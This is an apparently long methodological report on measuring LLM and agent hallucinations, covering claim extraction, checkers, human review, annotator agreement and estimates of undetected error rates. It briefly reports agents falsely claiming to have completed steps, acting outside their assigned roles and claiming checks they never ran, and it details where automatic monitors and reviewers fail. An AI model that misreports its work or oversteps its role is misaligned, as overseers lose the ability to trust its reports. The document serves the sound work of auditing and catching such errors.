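SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, automated more of the work. It adds a step that rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with the supplier's name. A language model then searches Google for evidence and decides whether the results support the fact. SAFE also sets a target number of facts, because under the 2023 score a system could do well by saying very little. An auditor measuring support from the source can keep the splitting and rewriting steps but should check each fact against the logged source instead of searching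 Google.

Newer methods are more selective about what to extract. Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, first removes content that nobody could verify, then resolves ambiguous wording where the context allows, and then splits the sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared it with three other splitters on the same 396 chatbot answers. They analysed 7,420 claims from VeriScore, 12,406 from Claimify, 22,786 from SAFE and 27,717 from DnD. If those answers contained 300 hallucinations, and every splitter preserved each one as a single claim, the rate per claim would be 4.0% with VeriScore and 1.1% with DnD. A claim-level rate therefore means little unless the auditor also names the splitter and gives the number of claims per answer.

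Researchers disagree about whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims further took two to four times the computation without consistently improving accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why. On one dataset, splitting improved accuracy when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when the checker reused the same evidence for every part. However, *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that when a three-part claim is left whole, a checker may approve all of it even if the evidence strongly supports only two parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its errors. An auditor has to split answers anyway to count claims, so it makes sense to find the supporting passage for each claim separately.

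#### Lost qualifiers, double counting and opinions

Splitting can remove a condition that made a sentence true. If the assistant describes the supplier's 5% rebate correctly but the splitter drops the $10,000 minimum order, the checker will report a hallucination that the splitter created. Splitting can also make an unsupported claim appear supported. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence describing a man named Miller as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a different Miller who designs buildings could support the claim.

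If every condition stays attached to a claim, one wrong date makes an otherwise correct claim count as wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached but scores each part separately. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes one core statement and two qualifiers. A wrong year loses one point out of three, and the checker still has the full context.

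They also show how splitting can count the same fact twice. Their splitter may repeat "played for Corinthians" with each trophy when it splits a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. This turns three pieces of information into four units, so they count repeated units only once. With this correction, their scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies were closer to human scores than those of two rival methods, but still differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average.

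A splitter may treat opinions and hypotheticals as facts, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that checking them can penalise a model unfairly. Metropolitansky and Larson had people mark which sentences contained a factual claim. DnD extracted claims from 97% of the sentences that contained none, and SAFE from 93%. VeriScore extracted claims far more sparingly, but it extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that did contain a factual claim, so any hallucinations in those sentences would go unexamined.

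An auditor should exclude only sentences that assert nothing checkable, such as "I hope this helps", and keep descriptions such as "written for a general audience". Claimify discards a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity, even when other parts are clear. That is reasonable for a fact-checking tool, but in an audit it would reward vague writing, so a person should review the discarded sentences.

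### Claims, responses, conversations and tasks

The same errors can produce very different hallucination rates depending on whether the rate is measured per claim or per response. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being a hallucination and each response contains 40 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that a response contains no hallucinations is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about 33% of responses contain at least one.

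Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the 33% figure. At an error rate of 1% per claim, responses average 0.4 errors each, however the errors are distributed. The share of bad responses is this average divided by the average number of errors per bad response. If errors are independent, bad responses average about 1.2 errors each, so 33% of responses are bad. If bad responses average two errors each, the share falls to 20%, and if they average four, it falls to 10%.

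The best legal system that Das and colleagues tested shows this on a small scale. It combined keyword search with GPT-5 and answered 149 questions about the GDPR, with an average of 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of claims were hallucinations, but 20% of answers contained one. There were 51 errors in 30 bad answers, or 1.7 each. Had the same errors fallen independently on answers of equal length, they would have spoiled about 29% of answers. (The 1.5% is an average of each answer's own rate. Dividing the 51 errors by all the claims gives about 1.9%, so an auditor should say which average they used.)

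Errors cluster partly because one mistake leads to others. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that expanded "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and its explanation then went wrong too. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less reliable, and they suspect that earlier errors were partly why. The auditor should count each unsupported claim but note when several have the same cause, since a builder may be able to fix them all at once.

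Hallucinations also cluster within conversations. In AuthenHallu, Ren and colleagues found them in 251 of 800 query-response pairs (31.4%) and in 163 of 400 dialogues (40.8%). If the two responses in each dialogue had been independent, about 53% of dialogues would have been affected. The counts imply that 88 dialogues had two hallucinated responses and 75 had one, so when one response contained a hallucination, the other did too about 70% of the time. Differences between topics and models may explain some of this clustering, since the rate for mathematical questions was 60% and the conversations came from 25 models of varying quality. Models also repeat earlier errors. *HalluHard* (2026) found that between 5% and 20% of incorrect references from the first turn of a conversation reappeared later, depending on the model.

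AuthenHallu's rates describe 2023 models and are based on a wider definition than the one given above. They include false statements about the world and 85 responses that conflicted with the user's input, such as one that described what amphetamine is when the user asked how to make it. The gap between the two rates is more useful today than the rates themselves.

The unit to report depends on who will use the figure. A reader of one memo wants the rate per response, while a manager of a customer service assistant may want the rate per conversation, because one wrong answer can spoil the whole exchange. For an agent, the natural unit is the whole task, from request to completion. The rate per claim helps builders locate errors, but trivial claims can easily lower it. An assistant that added 40 trivial, well-supported claims to every 40-claim answer would halve its rate per claim without removing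 any hallucinations. Whichever unit is reported, the auditor should sample whole responses or conversations and check every claim in them, since claims sampled individually can't show how errors cluster.

### Checking an agent's intermediate steps

An agent's final answer can look sound to someone who reads only that answer, even when an earlier step failed. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated industrial site. A user asked whether the water flow of a cooling unit, Chiller 6, had shown anomalies during one week. One agent downloaded the sensor history and confirmed that it included the right sensor. A second agent ran the anomaly detector, which returned nothing. A third agent, whose job was to summarise, answered that there were anomalies.

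A final answer can also be right by luck, as with the guessed medications in the hospital records, and then only the trace shows that the agent had no support for it. Some steps have effects that a correct summary won't undo, such as opening a repair order for the wrong machine.

Badave and colleagues audited 225 traces from six model configurations working on 42 maintenance tasks. Four specialised agents handled sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, and another wrote the final answer. An AI judge and a human reviewer each assessed every trace, and the human spent 8 to 12 minutes on each. The reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 traces with complete labels (68.3%), ranging from 52% to 81% across the configurations. Where they recorded a hallucination's location, 70 were in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in agents' reasoning and 11 in observations, so checking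 only the responses would have missed most of them.

The 68.3% includes failures that other auditors would call planning errors. The most common type, procedural errors, made up 38.5% of occurrences and covers both skipping a required step and falsely claiming to have completed one. Another type covers agents that acted outside their assigned role, even if what they wrote was correct. The two types closest to an unsupported claim were factual errors (65 traces) and references to things that never happened (17 traces). Between 29% and 36% of traces contained at least one of these two types, depending on how much they overlapped. Adding false claims of completion would raise that figure by an unknown amount. The tasks were a fixed set in a simulation, so the rate doesn't describe any deployed system.

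### Severity, blinding and disagreement

The choice of severity threshold can greatly change an error rate. On ChatGPT production traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 12.7% of the claims from its o3 model were incorrect and that 22.0% of responses contained a major incorrect claim. Responses averaged roughly nine claims, so if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The 22.0% figure is lower partly because errors cluster in the same responses and partly because it counts only major errors.

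A workable scale grades each claim by what would happen if the reader relied on it: nothing, some wasted work, or a wrong decision. Someone who knows how people use the output should assign the grade after deciding whether the source supports the claim, so that a harmless error isn't marked as supported. Small departures from the source can be serious. In the cardiology audit, 42% of the confirmed hallucinations involved numeric thresholds, and a slightly wrong threshold can put a patient on the wrong treatment.

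Annotators should not know whether the routine check flagged an output, what the builder expected, or how a colleague labelled it. People who know that a program has found an error in a trace are likely to look harder for one. Badave and colleagues call their human review blind, but each trace's file included the AI judge's verdict, which reviewers were told to ignore at first. Removing the verdict from the file would have been safer.

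At least two people should label part of the sample independently, and the auditor should report how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when hallucinations are rare, because two annotators who never flag anything agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the industrial audit, the AI judge and the human reviewers agreed on 78.6% of traces. Since both flagged most traces, they would have agreed on 60.6% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.456. For references to things that never happened, they agreed on 91% of traces, but kappa was only 0.176. At least one of them recorded this type in 24 traces, and both recorded it in only 3 of those.

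These figures compare a program with a person, and only one person reviewed each trace, so we don't know how often two human experts would have agreed. Ren and colleagues measured agreement between people for AuthenHallu. Three annotators labelled the same 200 dialogues and scored 0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. That score is usually considered moderate agreement. One annotator then labelled the other 200 dialogues alone.

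Practice improves agreement between annotators. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which sentences contained factual claims. Their agreement on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.72 in the final round, which they labelled independently. But annotators can agree on a wrong label. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found 3 annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. Two annotators who checked only that page would both have marked such a fact as unsupported.

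When experts disagree, the auditor should find out why before choosing a label. If one of them missed a passage, showing it to them usually resolves the disagreement. If they read the definition differently, the auditor should clarify it and relabel every claim the change affects, including those on which the experts had agreed. Sometimes two competent people understand the source differently. Ren and colleagues let the lead annotator decide such cases, which produces a clean dataset but hides the doubt. An audit can report a range instead. If experts agree that 30 of 400 randomly drawn outputs contain a hallucination and can't agree about another 12, the rate in the sample is between 7.5% and 10.5%.

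## What automatic checkers and human reviewers miss

Comparing every claim with its source is slow, so organisations usually leave routine checking to a program or to the person who will use the output. Both miss some kinds of error far more often than others. If a check can't detect a particular kind of error, it lets every error of that kind through.

Most automatic checkers test whether the source entails each claim, ask a second language model for a verdict, compare several answers to the same question, or apply fixed rules to numbers and citations.

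### Entailment models

An entailment model is a small language model that judges whether one text follows from another. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical procedure for checking an answer with one. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a similarity search finds the source passage closest to each claim. The entailment model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. The answer's hallucination score is 1 minus the average of these probabilities.

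A tool that averages scores across an answer's claims can hide an error. An answer with 39 fully supported claims and one invented claim scores 1/40, or 0.025, which looks almost clean. An auditor who uses such a tool should look at the worst claim in each answer instead of the average.

A checker that reads one passage per claim also can't combine passages. If one clause of a contract gives the supplier's 5% rebate and another sets the $10,000 minimum order, a checker that reads only the first may accept "the supplier offers a 5% rebate", which omits the minimum. The checker may also wrongly flag "revenue rose by 15%" as unsupported if the report gives revenue for 2024 and 2025 on different pages.

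Automatic checkers also have trouble with rewording. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared an entailment model with a language model acting as judge, and gave both the source text. On answers based on retrieved passages, the entailment model found 92.7% of the errors that human annotators had marked, against 91.5% for the judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase heavily, the entailment model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.522, close to the 0.5 that guessing would score.

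### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model prompted to find errors in an output. It handles paraphrase better and can combine passages, but many standard judge prompts include only the user's question and the answer. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its retrieved passages didn't say. A judge given this reply without the passages passed it in three separate runs, since declining to guess looks like good behaviour. The same judge flagged the reply when its prompt included the passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

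Using a more expensive judge doesn't make up for leaving out the source document. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Even with the document, all three had a balanced error rate above 20%.

The judge needs the actual source, but giving it only the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of its sensitivity. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from having the article, probably because it began flagging acceptable differences from the reference.

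Judges are also more likely to wrongly accept a claim that is absent from the source than one that the source contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), language models judged whether legal decisions supported various claims. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.2% of the claims that a decision contradicted but 9.6% of those it didn't contain. The other models showed the same pattern. A judge can point to a sentence that contradicts a claim, but has to go through the whole source to establish that a claim is absent. The invented growth forecast for 2026 is this harder kind of error.

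A judge's sensitivity can also drop sharply in an unfamiliar field. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on replies from mental health chatbots, and the GPT models caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations. On a second dataset, the same approach caught 1.6%. An auditor therefore has to measure a judge's sensitivity on the system's own outputs rather than rely on a published benchmark.

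### Agreement between repeated answers

Some checkers use no source. They ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of guessing. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, SelfCheckGPT, which generates a main answer with no randomness and then several more with randomness turned up. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main answer with every extra answer and gives a high score to sentences the extra answers don't support.

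Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning rather than wording. It groups answers that entail each other, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get the group's probability *p*, and computes the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. For ten equally likely answers, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3, if they all give different dates and zero if they all give the same date. The method suits cases like Adam Kalai's birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time.

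Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question fails to catch a mistake the model makes every time, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how often that happens with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of reading-comprehension questions. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. True but unsupported additions are probably even harder to catch this way. For example, a model that has learned that an election took place in 2016 will add the year each time, whether or not the source article gives it.

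A consistency-based checker can have high accuracy without catching any hallucinations. In the mental health study, SAC3, another such method, flagged nothing but was still 86% to 90% accurate because most of the replies were sound.

### Rules for numbers and citations

The simplest rule checks whether each number in the output appears in the source. It would catch the 12% forecast, because the supplier's report doesn't contain that figure. But it would pass "revenue was $46 million in 2024", because the source gives that figure for a different year.

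*FinVerify* (2026) sorts 190 errors by financial agents into five types. In 76% of cases, the value or field was missing from the cited source or inconsistent with it. Checking numbers against the source should catch many of these. Another 17% involved the wrong definition of a metric, the wrong formula or a wrong interpretation. For example, an agent might calculate a profit margin from operating profit when the question was about net profit, and every input would still match the source. The remaining 7% covered wrong periods, figures that weren't comparable (for example, because their units differed) and faulty arithmetic.

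More elaborate rules test relationships between numbers, such as whether subtotals add up. By construction, the rule-based checker in *FinVerBench* (2026) catches every error that breaks one of its rules and no others. It also can't distinguish planted errors from the ordinary noise in real company accounts.

Rules work very well where a calculation fully determines the answer, but most claims in a client memo can't be reduced to a formula. *FormaFin* (2026) uses a small language model to turn loan covenant clauses (conditions a borrower must meet) into formulas, then checks other models' answers against them. Over 2,527 questions, the formulas caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of wrong answers, depending on which model answered, and wrongly flagged about 5% of right ones. One model answered only 24.1% of questions correctly, yet 99.0% of its answers that passed the check were right.

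The easiest way to check a citation is to test whether its link works. This can catch fabricated web addresses, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of addresses were fabricated. But a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that over 94% of the links from the strongest models worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the citations were factually accurate.

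*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) has an example of each failure. One AI-written report stated that the UK competition authority closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the authority's page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. A link checker would pass this false claim because the page exists. Another report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys but cited a page that had never existed, so a link checker would flag the claim even though it is true.

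### K-FinHallu, a test on planted errors

Measuring a checker's sensitivity requires knowing where the errors are, and one way to do that is to plant them. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with 202 simulated conversations between a customer and an assistant, based on real Korean financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each planted one hallucination in every conversation, and people reviewed the results. Together with matching versions that had no hallucination, this gave 808 samples, half of them containing a hallucination. Twelve language models then judged each sample with access to the retrieved passages.

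The specificities below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the even split. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Model used as checker | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
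| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B missed only about 17 of the 404 hallucinations, but it flagged roughly 744 of the 808 samples, so people would have to reread nearly everything. It does little better than a program that flags every sample, which would score 0.50 for precision and 1.00 for sensitivity. Qwen3-8B flagged about 253 samples and was usually right, but it missed 189 hallucinations, almost half of the total. The strongest models do much better on both measures, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best overall, still missed about one hallucination in six. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may miss fewer.

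Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because few systems hallucinate in half their outputs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contained a hallucination and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 42 of the 50 and raise about 106 false alarms. Only 28% of its flags would be right, compared with 88% in the benchmark.

Cho and colleagues also found that larger versions of Qwen3, used as checkers, missed fewer wrong numbers but hardly improved at catching misused financial terms. The commercial models were good at catching refusals to answer when the passages contained the answer, but they often marked proper refusals as errors too. Tuning a system to satisfy such a checker would train it to guess when the passages don't contain the answer.

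Planted errors also differ from natural ones in their mix of types. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the benchmark's questions freely, an AI judge counted 282 hallucinations in 808 responses under the benchmark's wide definition. Of these, 189 were needless refusals, 58 were answers to questions the passages didn't cover, and 35 involved contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant content. The mix was different again in the paper's field test of a live Korean financial service. A checker's overall sensitivity depends on this mix, so its score on evenly planted errors may not match its sensitivity to natural ones.

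### The audit on cardiology guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* instead measures a checker on naturally occurring errors. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages. The system then rewrote any claim the checker refuted. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search set-ups.

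Only 284 of the checker's 606 flags were true hallucinations, and 235 were the checker's own errors. Counting every flag as a hallucination would therefore overstate the number of hallucinations about twofold.

Missed hallucinations are harder to count. The audit confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations, and a single run caught only 36% to 41% of them. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%, and only about 12% of those were flagged in all three runs. These percentages leave out any error that every run missed, because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged.

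To look for the rest, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. After correcting for how the 100 were chosen, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That sounds small, but the checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 of them would be wrong, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. Set against 284 correct flags, this implies a sensitivity of roughly 284/(284 + 452), or 39%, and the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%. (The comparison is loose, because the physician judged whether claims were clinically correct, not whether they matched the retrieved passages.)

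The paper's most favourable figure is that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this covers only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. The system had also accepted an estimated 452 wrong claims across 1,920 answers, nearly one for every four answers. Most of these presumably stayed in, because the system's rewriting targeted refuted claims.

All five errors the physician found were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers think a simple program that checked numbers and recommendation grades against the guideline would have caught four of them.

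False alarms also did harm, because the system acted on them. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in final answers. Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect when a model revised its work using feedback from a judge without access to the requirements. The share of requirements the model met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling it to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%.

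### Detectors that read an agent's trace

Organisations can also use programs that read an agent's trace and attach labels such as "verified". In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited several such programs of their own. Eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. One program counted an agent as having verified a result only if the agent ran the same calculation again.

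That rule misses corrections that the agent makes without comment. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6. The detector recorded no check, even though the agent had recovered from the fault. Agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the detectors could determine, depending on the model.

The detector also made the opposite mistake, counting any repeated calculation as a check even if the agent was stuck in a loop. If such an agent wrote "I double-checked this figure", the label would appear to support the claim even though the trace didn't. A human reviewer agreed with the verification label on 67 of 81 traces, but kappa was only 0.29 because very few traces contained a real check. Two annotators who hadn't seen the labels didn't agree with each other any better, which suggests that "verified" needs a tighter definition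 before anyone automates the labeling.

The measured rates were also unstable. Adeniji and colleagues ran some questions twice under identical conditions, with randomness turned off. The model gpt-oss-20b switched between right and wrong answers on 8% of them, and Mistral-Large-3 on 1%. Revising one detector cut the number of faults it couldn't classify from 56 to 6 out of 155 on the same traces. On a chemistry task, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% if server failures counted as wrong answers and 97% if they didn't. An auditor comparing rates from two different months should therefore confirm that the detector, the server and the treatment of failed runs stayed the same.

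The chemistry task also produced many answers that were grounded but wrong. When a lookup tool returned a wrong value, agents used it in 681 of 702 classifiable cases. They repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups.

### Human reviewers

Planted errors can also measure the sensitivity of people who approve AI output. Biro and colleagues planted four in a simulation of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency, for a stomach bug.

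In PCMED Project, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. Their average sensitivity of about a third is well below that of the better language models in K-FinHallu, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent a faulty draft unedited. So at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft and still sent the error. An organisation that treats an edit as proof of careful review would count those messages as checked.

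One of the four errors, missing the signs of an emergency, was closer to an omission than a hallucination. But the physicians had the training to recognise these errors without looking anything up, and a reviewer who has to search a 100-page report for a figure may well do worse.

#### Automation bias and fluent text

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. It develops when nearly every draft is fine, because careful reading rarely finds an error and attention drifts. Biro and colleagues suggest this happened in their simulation, where 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, and call the effect a "vigilance decrement". In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

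If reviewers become less careful as an AI system improves, they can offset part of the improvement. Suppose a system's true hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of hallucinations its reviewers catch also drops, from 60% to 30%. The rate of undetected hallucinations then falls only from 4% to 3.5%.

Fluent text probably makes this worse. In human writing, careless wording often goes with careless work, so readers have learned to treat clumsy sentences as a warning. A language model writes equally smooth sentences whether or not the source supports them, and the invented 12% forecast reads just like the correct revenue figures. Citations can mislead in the same way. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents' citations often make claims look plausible without linking them to evidence. In its example, a chemistry agent attributed reaction conditions to papers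 that had used different catalysts or substrates.

The simulation can't show how much of the failure was due to automation bias or fluency, because every physician worked from an AI draft. Some of them might have missed the signs of a blood clot without AI, and Medical Economics also mentions burnout and workload as possible reasons.

#### Ways to improve review

Arguably, these physicians had a badly designed task, and reviewers would catch more errors if they had links to the evidence, had to sign off on what they approved, and were occasionally tested with planted errors.

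There is a strong case for evidence links, because reviewers who have to search for the source will often skip the check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that autonomous systems are worth using only if checking takes much less effort than writing. Results from AI judges give some support for links. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer. For human reviewers, it would make sense to show the supporting passage next to each claim, because a bare link can reassure people who never open it. Reviewers would also find it hard to overlook the blank space beside a claim with no supporting passage, such as the 12% forecast.

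Sign-off makes the reviewer responsible but gives them no new information. The physicians in the simulation already had the final say over each message. Sign-off would mean more if the reviewer also had to record which passage supports each figure.

By planting a known number of errors, an organisation can compare that number with the number caught, which it can't do in ordinary review. Planting errors should also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers this way by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven that none of them found were all omissions.

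The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though. In K-FinHallu, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 on irrelevant answers planted by GPT-4o but 0.68 on those planted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were subtler. A hospital would also need a reliable way to remove each planted error before the message reached a patient.

Another option is to send human reviewers the claims on which two AI checkers disagree. In the cardiology audit, a second model disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the physician found 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 undisputed claims checked. This approach uses reviewers' time efficiently but would miss most of the errors. Undisputed claims were so much more common that they accounted for about two thirds of the estimated errors among accepted claims.

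None of these results comes from a trial that compared human reviewers with and without the improvement. An organisation that adopts an improvement could make that comparison itself by planting the same errors before and after the change.

### When two checkers share a blind spot

Adding a second checker helps less if both miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 40% of hallucinations. Both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss exactly the same ones. In general, if each checker has miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation φ, the share both miss is *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*). With *m* and φ both at 0.4, this is about 26%.

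Correlations of that size do occur. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, had three small models judge short factual claims without a source, after altering a number or a name in half of them. The average correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Among altered claims that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, about three times the share expected if their misses were independent. For changed names, they accepted 3.1%, which was 18 times the expected share. A further check used only when the judges disagree can't catch these cases. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text, the unanimous mistakes disappeared.

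Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The effective number of independent votes among *k* judges is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), which comes to about 2.2 here. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. (The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of those items may simply be debatable.)

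Pooling flags from several systems or runs helped in two of the studies above. Litvak's systems found 93 errors together, against 71 for the best one alone, and three runs in the cardiology audit caught nearly twice as many hallucinations as one. But both counts include errors flagged by only one system or run, rather than requiring a majority, so false alarms accumulate too, and Litvak didn't measure those. Repeating a check also helps only when its misses are partly random. In the cardiology audit, a second, stronger model reviewed the same five passages and endorsed 113 of the 235 flags that the human audit had rejected.

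A human reviewer and an AI judge can also miss the same error. If both read only the analyst's summary, they have to judge the 12% growth figure by whether it sounds plausible, and it does. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the supplier's report, a fresh calculation or a new database query. When two checks use the same evidence, multiplying their miss rates will understate how many errors got past both.

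## Calculating the undetected rate

An auditor can use several methods to estimate how many errors no check caught. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail without any visible sign, so the auditor should ideally use two and compare the results.

### The three rates as formulas

Let π be the true rate, Se the check's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Then:

- flagged rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)
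- undetected rate = π × (1 − Se)
- residual rate = undetected rate ÷ (1 − flagged rate)

Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 answers, 4% of which contain a hallucination, and a check for hallucinations has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. Of the 400 answers with a hallucination, the check flags 280 and misses 120. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 sound answers, so only 37% of its 760 flags are correct. The 120 missed answers are 1.2% of all answers (the undetected rate) and 1.3% of the 9,240 that passed the check (the residual rate).

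The flagged rate here is 7.6%, almost twice the true rate of 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw score is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. For this check the threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. The true rate is below that, so false alarms outnumber misses and the dashboard overstates the problem. The flagged rate also understates improvement. If the builder halved the true rate to 2%, the flagged rate would fall only from 7.6% to 6.3%.

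Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive the same residual formula for teams that can review only a fixed share of outputs. Once the true rate and the review budget are fixed, the sensitivity determines the residual rate, so a vendor who reports both sensitivity and residual rate has supplied only one piece of evidence. They also prove that AUROC, a common summary score for checkers that rank outputs by risk, gives equal weight to every possible review budget. In one of their experiments on maths problems, two scoring methods showed no clear difference in AUROC, but one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when only 5% of the answers could be reviewed.

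These formulas assume that someone corrects every hallucination the check flags. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the 280 correct flags, another 56 hallucinations remain uncorrected, bringing the total to 176 instead of 120.

### Working back from the flags

The flagged rate is easy to observe, and an auditor who knows Se and Sp can solve the first formula for π. The result is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

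π = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.076 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.026/0.65, or 4%. Multiplying 4% by 1 − Se, which is 0.30, gives an undetected rate of 1.2%.

The calculation works because the example gives the exact specificity. A real auditor has only an estimate, and small errors in it greatly distort the result when hallucinations are rare. Here the flagged rate stays at 7.6% and the sensitivity at 0.70, and only the assumed specificity changes.

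| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate | Estimated undetected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | −0.6% | Impossible |
| 0.93 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.97 | 6.9% | 2.1% |

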